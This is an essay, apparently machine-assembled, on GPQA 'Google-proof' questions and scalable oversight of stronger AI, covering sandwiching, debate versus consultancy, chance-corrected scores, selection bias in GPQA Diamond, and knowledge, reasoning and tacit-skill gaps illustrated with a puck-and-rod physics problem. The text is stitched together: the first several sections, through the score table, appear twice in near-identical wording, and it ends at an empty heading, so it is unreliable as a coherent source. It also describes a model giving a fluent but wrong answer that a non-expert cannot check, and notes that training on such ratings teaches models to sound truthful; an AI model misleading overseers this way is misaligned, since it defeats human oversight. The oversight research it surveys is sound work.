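# Google-proof questions and what non-experts with web search still lack

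## Google-proof questions and the supervision of stronger AI

A Google-proof question is one that skilled people from outside its field mostly get wrong, even with ample time and unrestricted web search. The best-known collection is GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. AI companies adopted it to test how much science their models can do, but it now has little room left to measure improvement. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the questions came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

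Rein and colleagues also had another use in mind for the questions, whose difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments" (quoted in *Safetywashing*, 2024). Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The overseer, a person or another model, must decide whether the system's answer is right. Someone who still cannot answer a GPQA question after half an hour on the web is in roughly the same position relative to a good model as all of us may one day be relative to systems that surpass every human expert. Whether that person is a good stand-in for future overseers depends on exactly what the person lacks.

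### An overseer who cannot check the answer

Suppose a man with no medical training asks a language model whether his mother, who has kidney disease, can safely take ibuprofen for back pain. The model answers that she can and gives a fluent pharmacological explanation. Doctors generally advise such patients against the drug, but the son doesn't know that, and a correct answer would have looked much the same to him.

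The problem goes beyond single conversations because developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters who cannot tell true from false will teach the model to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that we would most like AI to extend our abilities where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet we need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

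Sandwiching is a way to study this before AI systems surpass the best experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task at which a model is already better than non-experts but still worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people who are not clinicians try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. In the ibuprofen case, the son and others like him would question the model as they saw fit, and doctors would afterwards mark their conclusions. If some method brings non-experts close to expert accuracy, there is reason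 to hope, though not to conclude, that it will still work when no expert is able to check the answers.

Finding suitable non-experts can be difficult. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of their two tasks, one of which consisted of specialised exam questions. One participant scored 84% on those questions unaided, while the others scored 57%. The second task also had one unusually high scorer. The researchers excluded both from the results because a sandwiching experiment makes sense only if the participants lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply.

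One proposal for how the overseer should use the model is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the overseer, called the judge, decides between them. One copy of the model would tell the son that ibuprofen is safe for his mother. A second copy would argue that it is not, and might point out that the drug reduces blood flow to the kidneys. He could not have raised that objection himself, but he may be able to follow it and notice if the first copy has no good reply.

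*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited computing time who looks at a single answer can settle only questions in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof to check. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is far larger. This works because each debater attacks the weakest step of the other's case, which narrows the dispute to one small point. The judge needs to check only that point, however long the full argument would have been.

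All this assumes that the truth has an advantage in argument. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the assumption as the claim that telling the truth is easier than lying. Michael and colleagues say, slightly differently, that it must be harder to lie than to refute a lie. Neither version has been proved for human judges. If the son cannot follow the point about blood flow, or if the first copy can bury it under irrelevant detail, the second copy's correct argument won't help him.

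To find out whether the second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, tries to persuade a judge who can question it. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the experimenters assign the adviser the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. The son would talk to one adviser who insists that ibuprofen is safe, knowing that the adviser was as likely to have been assigned the wrong answer as the right one. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested "open" consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. That is closer to ordinary life, where a person asks one model one question and has to decide whether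 to accept the reply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also treats this situation as a form of consultancy.

Judges have generally done better with debate than with assigned consultancy, but many of the experiments create the judge's ignorance artificially. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a science fiction story and hid it from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. This information asymmetry is clean because everyone knows what the judge is missing. Kenton and colleagues object that the long-run difference between people and superhuman AI will probably extend to mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so hiding a text models only part of it. GPQA is appealing in this respect because nothing is hidden from the non-experts, who can look up whatever they like and still get the answer wrong.

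### Experts, outsiders and the web

Five of GPQA's eight authors, including Rein, also worked on the debate study by Michael and colleagues, and the question set's design reflects what an oversight experiment needs.

Specialists wrote the questions, each with four answer options, one of which is correct. Other specialists in the same field, who held a PhD or were working towards one, then tried to answer them. This was to check that the questions had right answers, since a question that experts also get wrong may be ambiguous or have a mistake in its answer key. Skilled people from other fields also tried the questions, with unrestricted access to the web. Their failures are evidence that the questions are Google-proof because they were used to difficult technical material, whereas a random member of the public might fail from not knowing how to read a scientific question at all.

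*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, while the non-experts answered 34% correctly after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. The experts' figure rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they acknowledged in retrospect. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead describe the discount as covering questions that the experts found to be flawed, which would place the fault with the question writers rather than the experts. On either reading, the expert answers that serve as the reference in a sandwiching experiment are far from perfect here.

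Rein and colleagues also made a subset called GPQA Diamond from the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-expert checkers got wrong. It has become the standard version for testing AI models. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts score 81.3% on it.

### Taking out the guesses

With four options, a person who knows nothing and guesses will be right a quarter of the time. Raw accuracy therefore flatters everybody, and it flatters the weakest most. The remedy is to rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect performance as 1:

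chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Suppose someone knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Their accuracy will be *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), and solving for *k* gives the formula above.

| Who answered | Question set | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web search | GPQA | 34% | 0.12 |
| Experts | GPQA | 65% | 0.53 |
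| Experts, acknowledged mistakes discounted | GPQA | 74% | 0.65 |
| Expert checkers | GPQA Diamond | 81.3% | 0.75 |

The experts' raw accuracy is less than twice that of the non-experts, but after the correction their score is more than four times as high. The third row is a little unfair because it excludes the experts' slips but not the non-experts'. A non-expert who misread a page or mistyped a number may well have recognised the mistake afterwards too. I would therefore use 0.12 and 0.53 to compare the two groups, and treat 0.65 as a sign that carelessness accounts for some of what the experts missed.

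## Google-proof questions and the supervision of stronger AI

A Google-proof question is one that skilled people from outside its field mostly get wrong, even with ample time and unrestricted web search. The best-known collection is GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. AI companies adopted it to test their models' scientific ability, but it has little room left to measure improvement for that purpose. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the questions came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

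Rein and colleagues also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Safetywashing* (2024), that the difficulty of the questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Scalable oversight methods are meant to let overseers supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, must decide whether an AI system's answer is right. Someone who still cannot answer a GPQA question after half an hour on the web is in roughly the same position relative to a good model as everyone may one day be relative to systems that surpass all human experts. Whether that person is a good stand-in for future overseers depends on what exactly he or she lacks.

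### An overseer who cannot check the answer

Suppose a man with no medical training asks a language model whether his mother, who has kidney disease, can safely take ibuprofen for back pain. The model answers that she can and gives a fluent pharmacological explanation. Doctors generally advise such patients against ibuprofen, but the son does not know that, and a correct answer would have looked much the same to him.

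The trouble goes beyond single conversations, because developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell true from false will teach the model to sound truthful. People would like AI to extend their abilities where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias*.

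In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to study this before AI systems surpass the best experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task at which a model is already better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people who are not clinicians would try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. In the ibuprofen case, the son and others like him would question the model as they saw fit, and doctors would then grade their conclusions. If some method brings non-experts close to expert accuracy, there is reason to hope,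 but no more than that, that it will still work when no expert can judge the answers.

Finding suitable non-experts can be difficult. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of their two tasks. On the task made up of specialised exam questions, one participant scored 84% unaided, while the others scored 57%. Something similar happened on the other task. They left both high scorers out of the results because a sandwiching experiment makes sense only if the participants lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply.

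Sandwiching leaves open how the overseer should use the model. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the overseer, called the judge, decides between them. One copy of the model would tell the son that ibuprofen is safe for his mother. Another would argue that it is not, and might point out that the drug reduces blood flow to the kidneys. He could not have raised that objection himself, but he may be able to follow it and notice if the copy defending ibuprofen has no good reply.

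Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited computing time, given a single answer, can settle only questions in a class called NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof to check. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger. Debate helps because each debater attacks the weakest step of the other's case, which narrows the dispute to one small point. The judge needs to check only that point, however long the full argument would have been.

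All this assumes, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) puts it, that telling the truth is easier than lying. In Michael and colleagues' slightly different version, it must be harder to lie than to refute a lie. Neither version is guaranteed to hold for human judges. If the son cannot follow the point about blood flow, or loses track of it among irrelevant details, it doesn't help him that one of the debaters was right.

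To find out whether the opposing debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, tries to persuade a judge who can ask it questions. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the adviser has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The son would talk to one adviser who insists that ibuprofen is safe, knowing that a coin toss may have decided what the adviser says. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested "open" consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. That is closer to ordinary life, where a person asks one model a question and has to decide whether to accept the reply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive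 Proof* (2026) likewise treats this situation as having the structure of consultancy.

Judges have generally done better with debate than with a consultant who must defend an assigned answer, but many of the experiments create the judge's ignorance artificially. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a science fiction story and hid it from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. This information asymmetry is clean because everyone knows what the judge is missing. Kenton and colleagues object that the long-run gap between people and superhuman AI will probably extend to reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so a hidden text models only part of it. GPQA is appealing because nothing is hidden from the non-experts, who can look up whatever they like and still get most of the answers wrong.

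### Experts, outsiders and the web

Five of the eight researchers who wrote the GPQA paper, including Rein, also co-wrote the debate study by Michael and colleagues. GPQA has the features that an oversight experiment needs.

Specialists wrote the questions, each with four answer options. Other specialists in the same field, who held a PhD or were working towards one, then tried to answer them. Their answers help to establish that each question has a right answer, since a question that experts also fail may be ambiguous or have a mistake in its answer key. Skilled people from other fields also tried the questions, with unrestricted access to the web, and their failure makes the questions Google-proof. Their skill matters because a random member of the public might have failed from not knowing how to read a scientific question.

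*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts reached an accuracy of 65%, while non-experts reached 34% after spending more than 30 minutes on average. The experts' accuracy rises to 74% if one discounts the mistakes they acknowledged in retrospect. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead describe the discount as covering questions that the experts found to be flawed. This difference matters because the first description attributes the errors to the experts and the second to the question writers. In both cases, the expert answers, which serve as the reference in a sandwiching experiment, are far from perfect.

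Rein and colleagues also picked out a subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, which has become the standard version for testing AI models. It keeps the questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-expert checkers got wrong. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* that experts score 81.3% on it.

### Taking out the guesses

With four options, a person who knows nothing and guesses will be right a quarter of the time. Raw accuracy therefore overstates what people know, and it does so most for those who know least. The remedy is to rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect performance as 1:

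chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Suppose someone knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Their accuracy will be *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), and solving for *k* gives the formula above.

| Who answered | Question set | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web search | GPQA | 34% | 0.12 |
| Experts | GPQA | 65% | 0.53 |
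| Experts, acknowledged mistakes discounted | GPQA | 74% | 0.65 |
| Expert checkers | GPQA Diamond | 81.3% | 0.75 |

The experts' raw accuracy is less than twice the non-experts', but after the correction their score is more than four times as high. The 0.65 figure is slightly unfair to the non-experts because it leaves out only the experts' slips. A non-expert who misread a page may well have recognised the mistake afterwards too. It is fairer to compare the non-experts' 0.12 with the experts' 0.53.

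### Why the gap looks larger on Diamond

The Diamond rule is sensible for an oversight experiment. *DualResearch* (2025) credits it with ensuring both reliability and difficulty. Michael and colleagues chose their debate questions in much the same way, from a set that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. But selecting questions by people's answers also selects for luck, which inflates the gap between those same people's scores on the selected questions.

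Suppose that three outsiders check each question and all of them guess at random. On average, none of them will be right on 27 questions out of 64, exactly one will be right on another 27, and two or three will be right on the remaining 10. A rule that keeps only the questions most outsiders got wrong removes those 10. On the 54 that are left, the guessers' average score is one in six, or 17%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The questions are no harder than before, because a fourth guesser whose answers weren't used in the selection would still average 25% on them.

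The same arithmetic applies to people who know something. Suppose every outsider has a 34% chance of answering each question correctly and every expert has a 65% chance. The outsiders' score on the retained questions drops to about 20%, while the two experts score 100% because the rule keeps only questions that both got right. The apparent gap is then 80 percentage points, although the true gap on each question is 31. Real questions do differ in difficulty, so Diamond surely contains many that are harder than average for outsiders, and some of the extra gap is real. But we cannot tell how much from the same answers that were used to select the questions.

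The expert checkers scored 81.3% on the Diamond questions, so they did not both answer every question correctly. Balachandran and colleagues word the rule for including a question differently, saying that both experts agree on the problem and its answer. Some questions were therefore probably included because an expert who first answered wrongly later accepted the official answer. That would make the inflation milder than in the worked example.

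New experts offer a better check. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Corrected for chance, that is about 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the original checkers. Selection would produce a difference in this direction, but it may not account for all of it, because the new experts may have had less time, less incentive or specialities that matched the questions less well. OpenAI now quotes 70% as the expert baseline.

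### A gap of unknown make-up

Even a perfectly fair pair of scores would not show how many answers a person could vouch for. Someone who ruled out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three would average 33% without being able to vouch for any answer. Someone who solved one question in eight and guessed on the rest would average 34%, and could vouch for the answers they had solved. These two people would make very different overseers, but the non-experts' 34% is consistent with either.

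The failures are just as hard to interpret, because a wrong answer gets the same score whatever caused it. The son with the ibuprofen question might never have come across the effect on blood flow, or he might have read about it and failed to work out what it meant for his mother's kidneys. The answer might also have depended on a feel for such patients that doctors acquire over years of practice and could not fully write down for him.

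The mix of what non-experts lack may also differ by subject. Diamond has 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology, and Balachandran and colleagues found that AI models trained for step-by-step reasoning did more than 25 percentage points better in physics than in the other two. They suggest that many of the physics problems break down into simpler mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology may depend more on knowledge or on steps specific to the field. That is a guess about AI models, and people with a search engine may struggle with different things. The human scores show that a wide gap between experts and non-experts remains after half an hour on the web, but not how much of it comes from missing facts, from reasoning the non-experts could not do, or from skill that no page could have given them.

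## Three explanations of the gap and how to tell them apart

The most direct way to learn what people lack is to supply it and see what changes. If non-experts reach expert accuracy once they are given the relevant facts, they lacked those facts. We can define each possible explanation of their failure in the same way.

The knowledge gap is the part of a non-expert's shortfall that would disappear if someone supplied the relevant facts. The reasoning gap is the part that would remain but would disappear if someone also showed the steps from those facts to the answer. The tacit-skill gap is the part that would remain even then but would close with coached practice. Tacit skill is ability gained through practice that its owner can't fully put into words, so written help can't fully supply it. A trainee has to do similar work, perhaps for years, beside someone who corrects the mistakes.

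### A puck and a rod

A wrong answer can fit all three explanations, as a short physics question shows.

> A small puck with 12 J of kinetic energy slides across frictionless ice, hits the end of a uniform rod and sticks to it. The rod has four times the puck's mass and was at rest, at right angles to the puck's path. How much of the 12 J turns into heat and deformation: none, 4.5 J, 6.0 J or 9.6 J?

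Most physicists would get this right, so it is easier than a Google-proof question should be, but it is short enough to work through.

Suppose a cell biologist tries the question with web search. She sees the words "kinetic energy" and "frictionless" and searches for conservation of energy. She learns that objects which stick together in a collision lose kinetic energy, which rules out "none". She then finds a page explaining that when a body of mass *m* hits a stationary body of mass *M* and sticks, the fraction *M* / (*m* + *M*) of the kinetic energy is lost. Here that is four fifths of 12 J, or 9.6 J, which is one of the options, so she picks it and moves on.

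The formula is correct for a rod hit in the middle. A blow to the end also makes the rod spin, and some of the energy she counted as lost goes into that spin. Let *v* be the puck's initial speed and *L* the rod's length. Momentum stays the same, so the joined bodies, with mass 5*m*, move off at *v*/5 and carry a fifth of the original 12 J, or 2.4 J. Their shared centre of mass lies 2*L*/5 from the puck, so the angular momentum about it is 2*mvL*/5. The moment of inertia about the same point is 8*mL*²/15. The energy of the spin is the square of the angular momentum divided by twice the moment of inertia, which comes to 3.6 J. The loss is 12 − 2.4 − 3.6 = 6.0 J.

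Perhaps the biologist simply didn't know that a free rod hit off centre both moves and spins, or that angular momentum has its own conservation law. In that case, giving her a short list of facts, including the formula for the moment of inertia, should be enough for her to get 6.0 J.

But she could have the whole list and still get the wrong answer. Tables usually give a rod's moment of inertia about its middle, so she might calculate the spin energy about that point and forget that the puck has shifted the centre of mass. She would then get 5.1 J for the spin energy and 4.5 J for the energy loss, which is again one of the options. If that is her problem, she needs to see the steps.

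A physicist who has solved many collision problems may hardly need the algebra. The end of a free rod is easier to move than its middle, so a collision there must lose less than 9.6 J of kinetic energy. The end responds like a body with a quarter of the rod's mass, which here equals the puck's mass. When a moving body sticks to a stationary one of equal mass, half of the kinetic energy is lost. The physicist could explain all this if asked, but probably not why it came to mind. If the biologist lacks this intuition, she may fully follow the written solution and still use the wrong formula next time.

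### Measuring the distance

To see how much each kind of help achieves, researchers would measure the non-experts' accuracy with web search alone, then add the facts, then the steps, then coached practice. Each gain becomes a share of the distance to expert accuracy:

share closed by facts = (accuracy with facts − accuracy with web) / (expert accuracy − accuracy with web)

share closed by steps = (accuracy with facts and steps − accuracy with facts) / (expert accuracy − accuracy with web)

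share closed by practice = (accuracy after practice − accuracy with facts and steps) / (expert accuracy − accuracy with web)

On GPQA, non-experts scored 34% and experts 65%, a gap of 31 percentage points. If facts raised the non-experts' score to 45%, steps then raised it to 60% and practice to 65% (these three numbers are invented), facts would account for about 35% of the gap, steps for 48% and practice for 16%. Correcting the scores for chance would not change these shares, because it multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor.

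A full worked solution includes the answer, so non-experts could copy it and score 100%, leaving no gap for practice to close. They would also score far above the experts, so the shares of the gap would add up to more than 1. A fairer version stops before the solution settles on an option, or shows the solution to a similar question. Each kind of help needs different people or different questions, because people can't forget a fact between two attempts at the same question.

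### Why the order matters

Facts help only people who can use them, so the share of the gap attributed to missing facts depends on whether the facts are supplied first.

Suppose each question requires both a fact and an inference. A person has the fact on a share *f* of the questions and, independently, can make the inference on a share *r*. The chance-corrected score is then *f* × *r*. The non-experts' score of 0.12 would fit *f* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.3, among many other pairs. For simplicity, let the target be a perfect score of 1, which is 0.88 above the non-experts' score.

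Supplying every fact raises the score to 0.3 and closes 20% of the distance, and help with the reasoning then closes the other 80%. If the help with reasoning comes first, it raises the score to 0.4 and closes 32%, and the facts then close the other 68%. The same people would seem to lack mainly reasoning skill in the first experiment and mainly knowledge in the second. Facts add *r*(1 − *f*) when they come first and 1 − *f* when they come last, so the worse people reason, the less the facts seem to matter when they come first.

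Ideally, studies would report scores with no help, with facts alone, with reasoning alone and with both. Reasoning is hard to provide alone because a worked solution normally contains the facts it uses. Researchers can partly address this by giving the same facts to good and bad reasoners. As expected, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* that larger AI models generally gained more from a relevant hint than smaller ones.

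The effect of practice is even harder to isolate. Someone who spends a year in a laboratory also picks up facts and ways of reasoning, so measuring practice first would credit it with almost the whole gap. The tacit-skill gap is meaningful only as the part that differences in facts and reasoning don't explain.

### Knowing which fact matters

The biologist may well have learned at school that a rod spins if you hit its end, and would have said so if asked directly. But she didn't think of it while reading a question about energy. Psychologists call knowledge inert when a person can state it but does not use it where it would help.

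In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) studied something very close to her mistake. They asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 mechanics problems on cards by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper. The undergraduates put problems about blocks on inclined planes in one pile and problems about rotating objects in another. The doctoral students grouped the problems by physical law, and so put together problems with no obvious resemblance. They also took longer at first, about 45 seconds per problem against the undergraduates' 30.

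In a second study, Chi and her co-authors wrote 20 new problems in which similar objects could call for different laws. Two used the language of energy although the main principle was conservation of momentum. One novice, whose sorting the paper shows in detail, labelled exactly those two "Conservation of Energy". A graduate student also misplaced four of the 20 problems. Surface features affect experts too. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, by Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, reports that experts relied mostly on the underlying principles but did worse when problems looked misleadingly alike.

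The novices knew plenty of facts about the objects. When Chi and colleagues asked one of them to talk for three minutes about inclined planes, he mentioned the angle, the height and mass of the block, the coefficients of friction and even conservation of energy, but he didn't give a procedure. The experts mentioned laws together with the conditions for using them, and the researchers could rewrite much of what they said as rules, such as using conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth. The novices' rules were mostly for finding some quantity, such as the mass.

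In a separate exercise, eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and the two groups' choices overlapped heavily. But when two physicists explained how they chose a method, they cited features that the problem did not state, such as "a before and after situation" or the absence of external forces. Two novices who had earned an A in mechanics cited "friction" and "gravity". According to Savelsbergh (2002), people in physics generally have to infer the features that matter using what they already know.

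These are small studies, and they probably exaggerate the contrast between the groups. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to 403 students in three classes. In the calculus-based class, 38% of students used Newton's second law as a category and 73% used energy principles, while none of Chi's eight novices had used either. Only 18% had a category for inclined planes, compared with half of Chi's novices. A non-expert with a doctorate in chemistry may also have much of what a physicist has, while the cell biologist has less, so a single figure for "non-experts" could hide different mixes of gaps.

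Where, then, does knowing which fact matters belong? One can make a case for each answer.

The gap looks like a lack of knowledge if a short piece of advice would close it. For example, someone could tell the biologist to check in any collision problem whether the objects stick together and whether the impact is off centre. That advice is knowledge about mechanics problems, and the experts' if-then rules suggest that people can write down much of this knowledge.

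The gap looks like one of reasoning if she could have worked out the relevance herself, by picturing the rod after the collision and asking where the energy might be. That would have taken one more inference and no new facts.

The case for skill rests on how experts seem to recognize problems. One of Chi's physicists had usually thought of a possible principle after reading about a fifth of the problem, which is very early for deliberate inference. Chi and her co-authors credit experts with "a great deal of tacit knowledge" that lets them see more in a problem than its words.

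Supplying the facts does not show which explanation is right, because whoever supplies them has already picked out the relevant ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, when they gave AI models facts extracted from a stronger model's reasoning. They note that the key facts might narrow the search for a solution even if the model's knowledge already included them.

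A better experiment would give some non-experts a textbook chapter that contains the necessary facts among many others, and give other non-experts only the necessary facts. If the chapter hardly helped and the short list helped a lot, the non-experts' problem would be choosing the relevant facts. Researchers could then teach non-experts a few rules for choosing facts and test them on new questions. If they improved, that would favour the knowledge explanation. If the rules failed but a demonstration of how to find the relevant fact worked, the problem would be reasoning, and if only long practice worked, it would be skill.

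Until someone runs such a test, a large gain from a short list of facts is at most an upper limit on what better search could do. A search engine can find the page on angular momentum, but the biologist has to know to look for it.

### What experts leave unsaid

The classic statement on tacit knowledge is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, is that people can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

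In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found something similar when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser that American laboratories had already built. Detailed written instructions existed, but everyone who succeeded had obtained some crucial knowledge through personal contact.

It would be easy to conclude that laser building depends on knowledge that nobody can write down. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, later came to think that he had been running several things together. He now distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge:

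- Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear, a situation that Collins calls "mismatched saliences".
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work, as in riding a bicycle. Science could explain it in principle, but the explanation would not enable anyone to ride.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with context. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf may be. He doesn't see how anyone could make such knowledge explicit.

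The three kinds feel alike to the learner because all of them usually come through contact with someone who has the knowledge. They also tend to occur together, but the intervention test would distinguish them. An expert who realised what the novice was missing could supply the relational kind in a sentence, so it falls under the knowledge gap. The other two need practice or long membership in a community. The biologist's failure to think of spin could be a case of mismatched saliences, because a physicist writing a web page on collisions would find spin too obvious to mention.

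The laser also shows that the boundary between tacit skill and stated fact can move. The length of one lead mattered because of its inductance, but early builders did not necessarily know this. They got a short lead by copying a working design. Collins treated this as tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* contains the objection that nobody seems to have had any knowledge of the lead, only a habit of copying. For measurement, this dispute matters less than when the inductance was identified. Before then, no one could have supplied it as a fact, so an experiment would have counted it towards tacit skill. Afterwards, it could be included in the written instructions.

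### Talking without doing

Some people have knowledge that comes from practice without having practised themselves. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, describes people who can talk expertly about a practical field without being able to work in it. They learn this "interactional expertise" by talking at length with practitioners. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, make the bold conjecture that such a person could in principle become so fluent that no test conducted in language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner. They call this the strong interactional hypothesis.

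Collins, who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, is his own best example. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he tried to pass as one of them. A physicist at Cardiff University set eight technical questions, and Collins's answers competed with those of gravitational-wave physicists, other physicists and other sociologists. Collins reports that his marks compared well with the specialists' and were markedly better than the other groups'. A reviewer in American Scientist points out that he can neither perform the experiments nor work through the mathematics. Collins and Evans say that an earlier test he passed had excluded mathematical questions.

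This is evidence against the idea that people must do science to answer questions about it, but it doesn't suggest that half an hour of searching is enough. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on an earlier book by the same two sociologists, has a separate, lower category called "primary source knowledge" for what people learn from a field's literature. People with this knowledge may not know what the field considers important. Non-experts with web access are in much the same position.

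An argument Collins had in 2000 illustrates the difference. Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, seemed to have a decisive reason to think its four-kilometre detectors would work. A 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the necessary level, and the greater length would provide the remaining sensitivity. In his notes on the conversation, Collins stops here and invites readers to work out what he said next. He asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the big detectors would need in order to have enough light. It had not, and Barish accepted that the new arrangement could add noise, though he considered this a technical problem that hard work would solve. Collins warns that a clear explanation may make readers feel they know as much as he does, even though they could not have come up with his question.

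The conjecture remains unproven. Collins and Evans did not really believe it when they tested blind people's ability to talk like the sighted, and were surprised that even this hard case did not reveal a limit. They admit that it is hard to confirm or refute, because a person who fails may have had too little conversation and one who passes may have learned from something else. Selinger and Mix object in *On interactional expertise* that Collins puts activists, critics, journalists and sociologists on the same level, which could make the category less useful. For example, a magazine journalist who interviews physicists may not be as good a judge of their work as Collins is.

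### What each explanation predicts

Non-experts would respond differently to help under each of the three explanations. Each column below assumes that one gap accounts for most of the failures.

| Help | Mostly a knowledge gap | Mostly a reasoning gap | Mostly a tacit-skill gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Steady gains while useful pages remain to be found | Gains for those who can work it out slowly, then a plateau | Almost no gain within hours |
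| Better search | Large gain | Small gain, unless it finds a worked solution | Small gain |
| The relevant facts | Most of the gap closes | Small gain | Small gain |
| Worked solutions to similar questions | Little gain beyond the facts they contain | Large gain, including on new questions | People follow them but improve little on new questions |

More time is the weakest test because all three explanations allow a small gain from it, and a real experiment might well find one. Better search is also ambiguous, because it can turn up the steps along with the facts. If the biologist found a forum post about a puck hitting the end of a rod, she would get both. Her success would look like evidence for a knowledge gap, even though she might not have been able to use the facts alone. Researchers would have to look at which pages people found as well as how many questions they got right.

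Supplying the facts separates the knowledge explanation from the other two fairly well, subject to the problem of selection. Taking the assistance away again helps separate reasoning from skill. The biologist could study the solution to the puck question and then try, on her own, a question about a lump of clay that sticks to the rim of a wheel. If she now looks for the spin and handles it correctly, she was missing a line of reasoning that one example could teach. If she understood the solution but searches for conservation of energy again, she probably needs practice. A single failure would prove little, since she may have needed more than one example. There is also no sharp line between a series of examples with corrections and coached practice.

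### Can a multiple-choice question test tacit skill?

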